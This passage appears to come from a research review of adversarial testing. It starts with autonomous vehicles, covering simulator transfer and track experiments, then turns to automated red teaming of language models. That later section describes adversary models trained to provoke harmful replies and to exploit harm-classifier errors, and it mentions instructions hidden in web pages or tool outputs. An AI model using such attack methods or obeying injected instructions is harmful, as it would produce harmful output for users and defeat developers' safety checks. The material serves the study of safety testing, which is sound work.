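Adv-BMT's 100 per cent is weak evidence of its skill, because the method starts from the collision. The ego vehicle keeps its recorded motion, so no driving policy has a chance to avoid the crash. In the second column, which is more informative, Adv-BMT's adversary runs into other traffic more often than the other adversaries do, which suggests that its path doesn't fit the scene.

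Kim and Choi report a score that a model can't inflate by starting from a collision. They gave each model the end of a recorded vehicle's path and measured how accurately it reconstructed the rest. Their model's average error was 0.57 m, and Adv-BMT's was 0.84 m. This tests ordinary driving, though, so a model that scores well can still be wrong about the seconds before a crash.

Retraining comparisons disagree with each other, which makes them a weaker guide. The *Adv-BMT* study trained a driving policy on 500 recorded scenes and 500 generated ones, with eight random seeds per generator. In ordinary recorded traffic, the policy then crashed in 11 per cent of scenes after training with Adv-BMT, 12 to 14 per cent with the other generators, and 14 per cent with recorded traffic alone. In new scenes made by Adv-BMT, the rates were 25 per cent with Adv-BMT, 29 to 31 per cent with the others,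 and 30 per cent with recorded traffic alone. Adv-BMT's small lead in recorded traffic therefore grew when the test scenes were its own.

Kim and Choi found the opposite in their retraining test, where Adv-BMT's scenes did worse than recorded traffic alone. Each group's own method ranked first in its own study. The two studies used different test scenes, and each group ran the rival method itself, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

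### Reinforcement learning against another search method

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reactive adversary trained by reinforcement learning finds more failures than a simpler search, which none of these benchmarks does. It compares an adversary trained with soft actor-critic against cross-entropy search, which draws values at random and shifts the distribution towards those that worked best. The search fills in the parameters of a behaviour template written in advance, while the trained adversary chooses steering and acceleration without a template, using 346 numbers from simulated laser sensors.

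The adversary drives in front of several cars that follow a standard rule for changing lanes and use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The adversary succeeds if two of these cars come closer to each other than a safe distance while it stays safe itself, so ramming counts as a failure. The table shows the number of successes in 1,000 simulations, averaged over four repetitions. The last column gives this number divided by the simulation time.

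| Scene | Method | Successes per 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy search | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane platoon | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy search | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

In the platoon, the search found far more failures both per simulation and per hour. A good template may explain this, because a vehicle in a single lane can do little except brake and accelerate. On the highway, the learner found 31 per cent more failures per simulation, and Chang and colleagues call it more sample-efficient there. But each of its simulations took more than three times as long, so the search found two and a half times as many failures per hour. If the learner's training runs are not included in the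 1,000 simulations, the search's hourly lead is even larger.

The learner's failures were more severe on the highway (a risk score of 0.40 against 0.23) but less severe in the platoon (0.11 against 0.17). The results for variety were also mixed. Chang and colleagues claim that the learner's failures are more realistic, based on how far the adversary's behaviour departs from that of a harmless driver. The averages favour the learner in both scenes, but the differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions. The study is better evidence for using reinforcement learning where nobody can write a good template than for a general advantage.

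### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A comparison of generators needs the same conditions for each in at least these respects:

- *Tested policies.* All generators face the same policies with the same inputs, and at least one of these policies has played no part in the search or the selection. A policy that replays a recording doesn't count.
- *Scenes.* The types, routes and starting traffic are the same, and so is the weight of each type in the average.
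- *Powers of the adversary.* This covers how many road users it controls, whether it may add new ones, how hard they can brake and turn, and whether they can respond to the ego vehicle.
- *Prior knowledge.* A hand-written template or a library of crash descriptions saves a generator much of the search. If one method has such help, the tester can give it to the others or measure how much it contributes.
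- *Computing budget.* The count includes training, runs with a surrogate and discarded candidates.
- *Selection.* Each generator submits the same number of scenes from the same number of candidates, or every scene counts.
- *Failures that count.* The same rule decides what a collision is, whether the adversary may cause it by ramming, and whether a careful driver could have avoided it.

The budget should be reported for more than one number of crashes, because a learner's training time is spent only once, however many crashes it goes on to find. Suppose a learner needs ten hours of training and then one minute per crash, while a search needs three minutes per crash and no training. The search takes less total time up to 300 crashes, and the learner takes less after that.

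Every comparison should include random sampling under the same limits, to show how many crashes the scenes and the policy would produce without any search. It should also report a margin of error that accounts for scenes sharing a route. With 800 independent scenes per generator and collision rates around 80 per cent, the difference between two generators has a margin of about 4 points at 95 per cent confidence. But SafeBench's 800 scenes lie on only 80 routes. If all ten scenes on a route tend to end the same way, the margin could be as large as 12 points, which is more than ScenGE's reported lead over ChatScene.

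## Whether adversarial strategies carry over to other policies, simulators and test tracks

An adversary learns against one driving policy in one simulator. Engineers want to know whether the crashes it causes would also happen with the next version of the policy, and eventually with a real car. The crashes may fail to recur because the new policy drives differently, another simulator models the cars' motion differently, or real sensors and roads differ from simulated ones.

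### Replaying a crash or running the adversary again

Testers can replay an adversary's recorded movements against a new policy, or run the trained network again so that it responds to how the new policy drives. A new policy may pass a replay only because its timing differs from the original policy's, so a rerun is the harder test.

Rerunning an old adversary against a new policy can still miss faults, because the adversary has learned to exploit only the old policy's weaknesses. To measure how much it misses, testers can train another adversary from scratch against the new policy. If the old adversary makes the new policy crash in 20 per cent of runs and the new adversary does so in 60 per cent, the old one causes crashes only a third as often. Kuutti and colleagues trained new adversaries for their second highway policy but didn't run the old ones against it, so their experiment compares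 the two policies but doesn't measure how well the adversaries transfer.

Fixed scenes often transfer between policies. At least two of SafeBench's four basic policies crashed in three quarters of its scenarios, although those policies were similar and drove badly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four stronger driving models in *Challenger*, all of which plan a path directly from camera images. They changed the path of one vehicle in recorded nuScenes traffic and rendered the result as video from six cameras. They kept a scene only if the changed vehicle hit nothing and the ego vehicle could safely follow its recorded path. The table shows how often the planned paths led to a collision, averaged over planning horizons of one to three seconds.

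| Driving model | Original scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 1.67% |

The program chose the adversary's path without using a driving model, so these scenes are hard in general rather than aimed at one model's fault. Xu and colleagues also report that behaviour discovered for one model often works against the others. But the video is fixed, so every model receives the same view at each moment. This removes the timing differences that can spoil a replay, so transfer should be easier than in closed-loop tests.

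Xiao and colleagues ran the same trained adversary against three driving policies in closed-loop simulation. The share of crashes that were avoidable under the Fuzzy Safety Model was 88.7 per cent with the original policy, 87.8 per cent with a simpler version of it and 86.0 per cent with a different design, CTG. These percentages do not measure how often each policy crashed. When they moved the adversary to recorded Chinese highway traffic, the avoidable share fell to 76.4 per cent.

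*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports failure rates for three policies tested at the same adversarial intensity. The Intelligent Driver Model and a policy based on lane maps each failed in 51.43 per cent of runs, and a hybrid policy called BITS failed in 25.71 per cent. These percentages match 18, 18 and 9 failures in 35 runs. If each policy was tested in 35 runs, the two higher rates each have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so their exact agreement is little evidence that the two policies are equally robust. The Intelligent Driver Model's collisions were spread evenly over the front, side and rear, while the lane-map policy's had a different pattern. The paper concludes that the adversary adapts to each policy's weaknesses, but the pattern could also change without any adaptation, because two policies that respond differently to the same manoeuvre can be hit in different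 places.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests the transfer of driving policies rather than adversarial strategies. It runs each retrained policy against several scene generators, which can show whether the policy has learned to handle danger or only the kinds of scenes one generator produces. It also uses 500 scenes from recorded traffic because generated scenes can be biased.

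When an adversary is used to estimate a crash rate, how well it transfers mainly affects how many runs the test needs. Feng and colleagues reused the traffic they had prepared for one vehicle model, without refining it, to test a second model. The estimate was accurate, and the test was about 10³ times faster than one in ordinary traffic, a speed-up of the same order as for the first model.

### Repairing a crash in a more accurate simulator

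Training in an accurate simulator can be too slow, while a cheap simulator may produce crashes that wouldn't happen in the accurate one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, combine the two with the backward algorithm, the method that Koren and Kochenderfer had used to refine crashes found by Go-Explore. It works as follows:

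1. A reinforcement learner finds a crash in the cheap simulator.
2. The program translates its actions for the accurate simulator. If the cheap simulator uses steps of 0.5 seconds and the accurate one steps of 0.1 seconds, it repeats each action five times.
3. Training in the accurate simulator begins ten steps before the end of this run. The adversary has only a short stretch to learn, and it may deviate from the original actions.
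4. When a batch of runs contains a crash, the starting point moves back four steps. It also moves back if the adversary reaches a limit on training without causing a crash.
5. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a crash, the program rejects the original crash as spurious. Otherwise training continues until the adversary can cause a crash from the beginning of the scene.

The algorithm can adapt a crash that narrowly fails to carry over to a more accurate simulator. If a pedestrian collides with the car in the low-fidelity simulator but misses it by half a metre in the high-fidelity one, the adversary only has to learn a small correction near the end of the pedestrian's path before it adjusts the earlier steps.

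Koren and colleagues tested this on the crosswalk scene with four artificial differences between simulators. The table shows how many simulator steps each method needed to find a crash. The adversary starts with a new network in the fourth column and with the network it trained in the simulator that takes less compute in the fifth.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Steps in cheap simulator | Accurate simulator: direct search | Accurate simulator: backward algorithm, new network | Accurate simulator: backward algorithm, old network |
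|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter on sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Simple model of perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | – |

The backward algorithm needed between 4.7 and 44.1 per cent as many steps in the accurate simulator as the direct search, and the crashes it found were more likely in every case. Reusing the old network saved more steps when it worked. In other trials it found no crash although a new network did, perhaps because the old network had already stopped exploring. The old network couldn't be reused in the perception case because the actions had a different format.

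The total saving depends on the speed of the low-fidelity simulator as well as the number of accurate steps saved. In the third row, even with the old network, the method saves time only if the low-fidelity simulator runs at least 2.7 times as fast per step as the accurate one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports that its low-fidelity simulators ran a test 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the accurate ones. In the third row, the method would have taken longer than a direct search at a ratio of 1.8, and about a third less time at a ratio of 4. In the other three rows, a ratio of 1.3 is enough for the method to save time.

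Koren and colleagues also ran the algorithm in NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, where it found a crash after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

However, all these tests used the same driving policy, which ignores pedestrians who aren't yet in the road. Because the fault was in the policy, it was present in both simulators from the start. Every test also ended in a crash, so the results don't show how reliably the program rejects spurious crashes.

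The algorithm can't start from a crash that never occurs in the low-fidelity simulator. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this could make an estimate of the total probability of failure much too low, but they consider it less of a problem when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure.

SimFusion is designed to avoid missing such crashes. It first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict when both will give the same result on whether the car fails. During the search, it uses the faster simulator only where the classifier predicts a match with high confidence. Sorokin and colleagues tested this with two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. In the same time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the accurate simulator, and all of them were confirmed in the accurate simulator. If no scenario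 in the initial sample fails only in the accurate simulator, the search may run later ones of that kind in the faster simulator and miss the failures.

### Running the same tests in two simulators

A more accurate simulator isn't always available, and two simulators of similar quality can disagree. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, counted how often two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, disagreed. The tested system, PeVi, warns a driver about pedestrians. For each test, a genetic search chose the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. A test counted as unsafe if it produced a collision or near miss and PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian.

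The search produced 400 tests in each simulator, and Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other one.

| | PreScan tests run in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC tests run in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the original simulator | 229 | 236 |
| Still unsafe in the other | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Now safe because PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| Now safe because there was no near miss | 106 | 24 |
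| Safe in the original, unsafe in the other | 38 of 171 | 0 of 164 |

A tester who made only one of these comparisons would reach a very different conclusion depending on which one it was. PeVi never brakes, so the changes in the fourth row must come from how the simulators move the car and the pedestrian. With a policy that controls the car, such differences could grow during the run, because a small change in distance can change when the car brakes.

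In both simulators, PeVi failed the test whenever the car travelled at 20 m/s or more. Borg and colleagues found no other condition that consistently explained the failures in both. An engineer might therefore trust the conclusion that PeVi works badly at high speed, even without trusting the result of any individual test.

Testers can also search specifically for failures that occur in more than one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, looked for road shapes on which lane-keeping software leaves its lane. They counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in the other simulators. When they searched in one simulator, 47 per cent of the failures were valid. The share rose to 70 per cent when they ran each road in two simulators and favoured roads on which the software failed in both.

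Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that a failure is real, because they can share an error, such as tyres that grip too well. A real fault may also appear only in the simulator that models the relevant sensor properly. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) compared two general-purpose simulators with a digital twin of a small physical car, and found that the two together predicted the twin's failures better than either did alone. But the twin is also a simulation, so this is only indirect evidence about the car.

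None of these replication studies used an adversary that reacts to the ego vehicle. Such an adversary might adjust to another simulator's physics, as it can to a policy with different timing. It might also fail if it learned to exploit an error in the original physics. Testers could check this by running a trained adversary in a second simulator and comparing its collision rate with that of its replayed trajectories.

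### A real car among virtual adversaries

Feng and colleagues used dense reinforcement learning to train adversarial traffic in digital copies of two Michigan test tracks, a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the urban streets of Mcity. They then used that traffic on the real tracks to test a Lincoln MKZ hybrid driven by Autoware.

The car and the road were real, but all the background vehicles were simulated in SUMO. Roadside radio units sent the simulated vehicles' positions to the car with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. At 30 m/s, the car travels about a metre in that time. The units also sent the car's position back to SUMO so that the simulated vehicles could react to it. In a crash, the car drove into a simulated vehicle's position without any physical contact.

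The adversarial tests estimated crash rates with a margin of 30 per cent after about 156 tests at the American Center for Mobility and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues calculate that ordinary traffic would have required 2.5 × 10⁷ and 2.1 × 10⁷ tests, about 160,000 and 180,000 times as many.

These speed-ups are much larger than the factor of about 2,000 in the highway simulations, but the traffic was also different. With the detailed traffic model, the track tests would still have taken around 10⁴ laps, too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues replaced it with a simpler model that adds random variation to the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. The estimated crash rate describes Autoware in this simplified traffic and isn't a forecast for Michigan's roads.

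The small number of tests also implies that crashes were common. With N tests, a margin of 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence is possible only if the share of tests that end in a crash is at least

1 / (1 + N · (0.3 / 1.645)²).

This gives 16 per cent for 156 tests and 20 per cent for 117, or roughly 25 crashes on each track.

Autoware received the other vehicles' positions directly from the radio messages. Feng and colleagues also drew the virtual vehicles into the camera images, but the car didn't have to detect them. The experiment therefore tested planning, control and the car's physical response, but not perception. It also had no independent check on the crash rate, because running 25 million tests on a track isn't feasible.

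### Simulated failures with a physical pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo 3.5 with a physical obstacle at the GoMentum Station test site in California. Their car, also a Lincoln MKZ, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform started across the road, paused and then continued. Apollo had to detect the dummy with the car's laser sensor.

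Fremont and colleagues first simulated the scene 1,294 times in a digital copy of the site, randomly varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2 per cent of runs. They then selected seven cases from these simulations for the track.

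| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Both cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, one in two of four runs and the other in three of four. With only eight runs, the true recurrence rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent, even if the runs were independent. The simulation was still informative, since only one of the other 15 runs was unsafe.

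Testers can't judge a simulator only by how many of its failures recur on the track, because its safe results are much more common and can also be wrong. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 simulated cases, about 16 of the 26 unsafe ones would also be unsafe on the track, but so would 85 of the safe ones. This probably exaggerates the number of missed failures, because the one safe case that proved unsafe on the track was near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

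Results for the same case also varied widely on the track. In one case that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. Part of this variation arose because someone had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended. But when Fremont and colleagues fed the measured timings back into the simulator, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully model a slight uphill slope. Five simulations with identical settings also differed, so some of the variation comes from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

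Fremont and colleagues traced four of the six unsafe runs to Apollo's planning, which switched between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Feng and colleagues' set-up could not have revealed a detection failure, because it supplied the positions of other road users.

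### What would show transfer to real traffic

In neither track experiment did a reactive adversary control a physical road user. Feng and colleagues' adversaries could react but were virtual, and Fremont and colleagues' dummy followed a fixed programme that came from random sampling, not from a trained adversary. A stronger test would have a trained network steer soft, crashable target vehicles that the tested car must detect for itself. The adversary would then be bound by real physics and could no longer change lanes in one second, as it does in simulation. This would require better equipment, since Fremont and colleagues' platform couldn't even start the pedestrian when the car reached a certain distance, as they had originally wanted.

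Such a test would still take place on a closed track. To show that the results apply to public roads, testers could publish an estimated crash rate for one version of a driving system before a fleet uses it, then compare the estimate with the fleet's actual rate. If the system were as safe as an average human driver, the fleet would have to drive about 16 million miles to measure that rate to within 30 per cent. The software would have to stay the same throughout, or the measured rate would combine the results of several policies.

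Near misses are more frequent than crashes and could provide an earlier check. Testers could record in advance which situations the adversary exploits, such as a cut-in followed by a second car closing the gap, and see whether the fleet has more near misses in those situations than in others that look equally dangerous. None of the studies described here makes either comparison.

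## The same method applied to testing language models

Developers test language models by trying to provoke harmful replies, a practice called *red teaming*. In the automated version, one language model writes prompts, the tested model replies, and a classifier scores each reply for harm. If the first model learns from the scores, it is an adversary like the traffic agents.

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats red teaming as a case of adaptive stress testing. Mykel Kochenderfer, a co-author, had worked on both the aircraft and crosswalk studies. Li and colleagues mention another example, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to search for prompt changes that make language-model planners fail.

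### Probable text in place of ordinary traffic

In ASTPrompter, the adversary and the tested model take turns continuing a harmless conversation from Reddit. Suppose the conversation so far is s, the adversary adds the text a, and the tested model replies with s′. The adversary's reward is

R = α · U(s′) + ζ · U(a, s′) + γ · log p(a | s) / length(a).

U is the probability that a text is unsafe, according to the classifier Llama Guard 3. The first term scores the reply alone, and the second scores the adversary's text and the reply together. In the third term, p(a | s) is the probability that the tested model would have written a itself, and length is measured in tokens, the words or parts of words in which a language model writes. The third term lowers the reward for improbable text, so it has the same function as the naturalistic model in driving.

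The reward differs from the one used in adaptive stress testing in two ways. First, in driving, any crash scores higher than any near miss, but here the terms are added together, so a fluent text that provokes nothing can score higher than an odd one that succeeds. Second, because of the division by length, the reward doesn't necessarily favour the most probable text. Five tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁵, while twenty tokens with a probability of 0.12 each have a joint probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The reward still favours the second text because its average probability per token is higher.

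Hardy and colleagues trained the adversary by preference optimization, as Nie and colleagues did for traffic, using pairs of continuations ranked by the reward. The adversary and the tested model both start as copies of Llama-3.1 8B, which was trained to continue text but not to refuse requests. The table shows the results of three-turn conversations. Log perplexity is the negative of the average log probability per token, so a lower value means more probable text.

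| Source of the adversary's text | Replies rated unsafe | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Copy fine-tuned on prompts that draw toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier method | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Prompts written by human testers | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained copy | 2.6% | 3.07 |

The abstract claims a success rate 5.1 times higher with inputs 2.1 times more likely, but these figures seem to come from comparisons with different baselines. The factor of 5.1 matches the comparison with the fine-tuned copy, which had about a fifth of ASTPrompter's success rate but produced slightly more probable text. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter and applies to each token.

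Hardy and colleagues also say that the attack hardly changes perplexity compared with the untrained copy. But the difference of 0.6 makes each token about 1.8 times less probable, so a 20-token text becomes about 160,000 times less probable. All these results come from a single training run.

### How often the tested model fails

Failures are far more common in these tests than in driving. The untrained copy provoked an unsafe reply 2.6 per cent of the time. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an untrained model wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and 18,444 of them, or 3.7 per cent, drew an offensive reply. At such rates, it takes around a thousand random prompts to estimate the failure rate to within 30 per cent, whereas Feng and colleagues' simulated car would have needed 190 million runs for the same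 precision.

The adversary therefore has much more to learn from. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used GRPO, in which the adversary writes a group of 16 attacks for the same harmful request and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all 16 succeed or all fail, it learns nothing from the group. Early in training, about 4 per cent of attacks succeeded, yet 39 per cent of groups were mixed, containing both successes and failures. By the end, 40 per cent of attacks succeeded and 89 per cent of groups were mixed. At the simulated car's crash rate, only about one group in 400,000 would be mixed.

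Models with safety training fail less often, and some of their failures are too rare to measure by random sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare outputs, with the same correction p(x) / q(x) as in traffic testing. It defines a failure as the output of one particular token, which a program can check exactly.

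### The harm classifier as a collision check

A simulator detects a collision by checking whether two shapes overlap, but a harm classifier has to judge what a reply means, and it is sometimes wrong. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags every harmful reply and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 10,000 replies it flags 10 harmful and about 100 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the reported failures are false. An adversary trained on these scores will then learn to produce more prompts that mislead the classifier.

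In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), an adversary found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier labelled toxic from a safety-trained version of LLaMA2, which had an official toxicity rate of 0 per cent on a standard test. Four of the replies appear in the main text. In one, the model politely tells the user that becoming a doctor is not realistic because the user is a language model. The classifier gave this a 94 per cent probability of being toxic. Another reply, given 51 per cent, claims that college football is not a real activity. Both replies are wrong but not toxic, so the count of 196 is weak evidence of how often LLaMA2 produces toxic text.

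The shape of the reward can add to the problem. Perez and colleagues used −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9, and 4.6 when r is 0.99. The adversary therefore gets the highest reward for the replies that the classifier is most certain are offensive, which may not be the most harmful ones.

Faults elsewhere in the test can also produce false successes, much as an impossible lane change can produce a false crash. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) lists unavailable safety filters, filters that let everything through when they broke down, and correct refusals that the scorer counted as successful attacks.

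Several studies check the results with a measure that the adversary did not train on. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses a different language model as judge in the final test and reports substantial agreement with human raters. This catches weaknesses that only the first judge has, but not those that both judges share. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search to find questions that a model answers wrongly, and it compares each answer with a verified one instead of judging harm. This check is nearly as reliable as checking for a collision, but it works only for questions with a known answer.

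### Ramming and improbable text

Without a restraint, an adversary can start producing nonsense. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the reward for variety, its adversary produced only a narrow set of prompts, some of which just repeated a few words. A common restraint penalises the adversary's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model it started as. Like the penalty in adaptive stress testing, this keeps the adversary close to ordinary behaviour.

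Improbable text resembles unnatural driving, but it isn't unfair in the way that ramming is, because a language model can always refuse or give a harmless answer. Even a very strange prompt therefore reveals a fault if the reply is harmful. But a model that refuses everything is as useless as a car that never moves, so Tava also measured how often the tested model refused harmless requests.

Prompting a model with text that is already harmful is closer to ramming the tested car, at least if the model only continues what it reads. Perez and colleagues found that the methods that provoked the most offensive replies also tended to write more offensive questions. Up to 19 per cent of the questions written by adversaries trained by reinforcement learning were offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent for the model without that training. Paid human testers had a higher share than either, at 36 per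 cent.

ASTPrompter's reward encourages such text. Its second term is meant for cases where two harmless texts become harmful together, but the adversary can also earn it by writing something harmful itself. In the main test, the classifier rated 57 per cent of the combined texts unsafe, but only 39 per cent of the replies alone.

Hardy and colleagues' transfer test supports the same conclusion. They trained four adversaries, each from a different model, and ran each one against all four models. Average unsafe scores were between 0.66 and 0.76 for every model when the adversary was based on Mistral-7B, but only 0.06 to 0.07 when it was based on TinyLlama. Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral had no safety measures in its original training. If that made it a weak target, the other adversaries should have scored higher against it than against the rest, but they did not. The scores depended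 almost entirely on which adversary wrote the provocation, which is what we would expect if the tested models mostly continued in the tone they were given.

They also used the adversary's texts as negative examples to retrain GPT-2, an older model. The unsafe score of its replies fell by about half, but the score of the whole exchange fell by only 12 to 15 per cent. The second figure understates the improvement because the exchange includes the adversary's texts, which retraining GPT-2 can't change.

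### Repeated crashes and repeated prompts

Mode collapse is at least as strong in language as in traffic. Perez and colleagues trained an adversary that drew an offensive reply with more than 40 per cent of its questions, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the same word. A stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model preserved more variety but lowered the success rate. With the strongest penalty they tried, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by the human testers.

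Hong and colleagues tried to get both by rewarding novelty. Their reward adds an entropy bonus and two scores for how little a prompt resembles earlier ones. One score counts shared word sequences, and the other compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Against a small model that continues film reviews, the novelty rewards increased variety without reducing the share of toxic replies. The entropy bonus alone had little effect. Neither a higher sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, nor a different divergence penalty did both. This is consistent with the argument about driving that making actions more random doesn't by itself produce different crashes.

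In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first have a language model produce thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question that a second model uses to judge whether the reply meets the goal. The adversary then makes several attempts at each goal and receives a higher reward for an attempt that differs from the earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues measure the difference from the most similar earlier attempt, whereas Corso and colleagues used the average difference in the crosswalk scenario. In one version, Beutel and colleagues also remove the part of each embedding that describes the goal, so that only differences in style or tactic count.

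They tested this against GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, a variety score of 0 means the attacks were identical, and higher scores mean they varied more. The last column shows how often the reply met the specific goal.

| Method | Harmful replies | Variety | Variety of style | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example attack, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 | – |
| Reward for harm only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0% |
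| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1% |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 15% |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 3% |
| Same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 3% |

The generated goals and repeated attempts recovered much of the lost variety but moderately reduced the success rate. However, the adversary mostly ignored the goals. The reward for success is the average of the goal score and a general harm score, so an attack that provokes some other kind of harm still gets half the reward. Multiplying the two scores would close this loophole but make rewards scarcer. In a second task, where the adversary hides instructions in web pages or tool outputs, only the goal score counts. The success rate on that task rose from 2 per cent without training to between 32 and 42 per cent with it.

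In recent experiments, Tava trained three adversaries with a reward for success alone and tracked this narrowing by measuring how much each one's attacks on the same request differed. Variety first rose in two of the runs, to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value, and then fell in all three, to 0.61–0.63 times that value. Success against the original tested model rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Testers could therefore save copies of the adversary throughout training and also test with the earlier ones. Tava ended the runs after looking at interim results, which makes the stated confidence intervals less reliable, but the three runs agree closely.

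In these runs the tested model also kept learning, unlike the fixed policies in driving. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares this setup with one where the tested model stays fixed. Updates to the tested model delayed the narrowing, but the two versions had converged by the 24th iteration, so updating the tested model doesn't seem to prevent collapse.

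*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that the more successful of its trained adversaries also produced more varied attacks. This doesn't contradict Tava, who followed single adversaries over time instead of comparing finished ones. Even the best of the trained adversaries produced slightly less varied attacks than the untrained model. An extra reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse completely.

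As in driving, measures of variety can rise without the adversary finding a new fault. *PIPETTE* (2026) finds that adversaries can satisfy a variety term by rewording a few strategies, and it adds a reward for strategies the adversary hasn't covered yet. Beutel and colleagues note that the attacks from Hong and colleagues' method look fairly uniform to a human reader despite their variety scores. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tried published remedies that act on single tokens, and none improved variety. It suggests that the narrow range of attacks may explain why a model trained against them still did badly against other kinds of attack.

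### No physics and no traffic

Tyre grip limits how a car can move, and recordings show how people drive. Text has no comparable limits, because anyone can type any sequence of characters. Testers could fit a model to recorded chats, but someone trying to break a chatbot will deliberately write things that ordinary users don't. Few drivers set out to cause a crash, so rarity in ordinary traffic is a better guide to risk than rarity in ordinary conversation.

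ASTPrompter measures probability with the tested model itself rather than a model of users, as if the ego vehicle's own driving style defined normal traffic. In the first table, prompts by human testers have a log perplexity of 4.28, compared with 3.07 for the untrained copy, so by this measure, human writing is less natural than machine text. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to reword prompts so that the replies become more toxic, and human raters found the reworded prompts natural. Human ratings are better evidence of realism, but collecting them is too slow to provide a reward at every training step.

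Red teaming also has no equivalent of several road users interacting. A chatbot conversation proceeds in turns, usually with one person, so two prompts can't act at the same time the way one car can block an escape route while another cuts in. The closest case is Beutel and colleagues' second task, in which the model reads a harmless user request together with a web page that contains hidden instructions. Only the web page is adversarial, which corresponds to one hostile car among normal traffic.

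### Remedies tried in both fields

The two fields use many of the same remedies. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains an adversary to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, the same target that Sinha and colleagues set for their corrected learner. A vast number of nearly harmless prompts could still outnumber the harmful ones in the adversary's output, as harmless runs do under a large entropy bonus. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats the search as probabilistic inference, an approach also used to sample failures of autonomous systems. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds constraints to the decision process, as FREA does in traffic.

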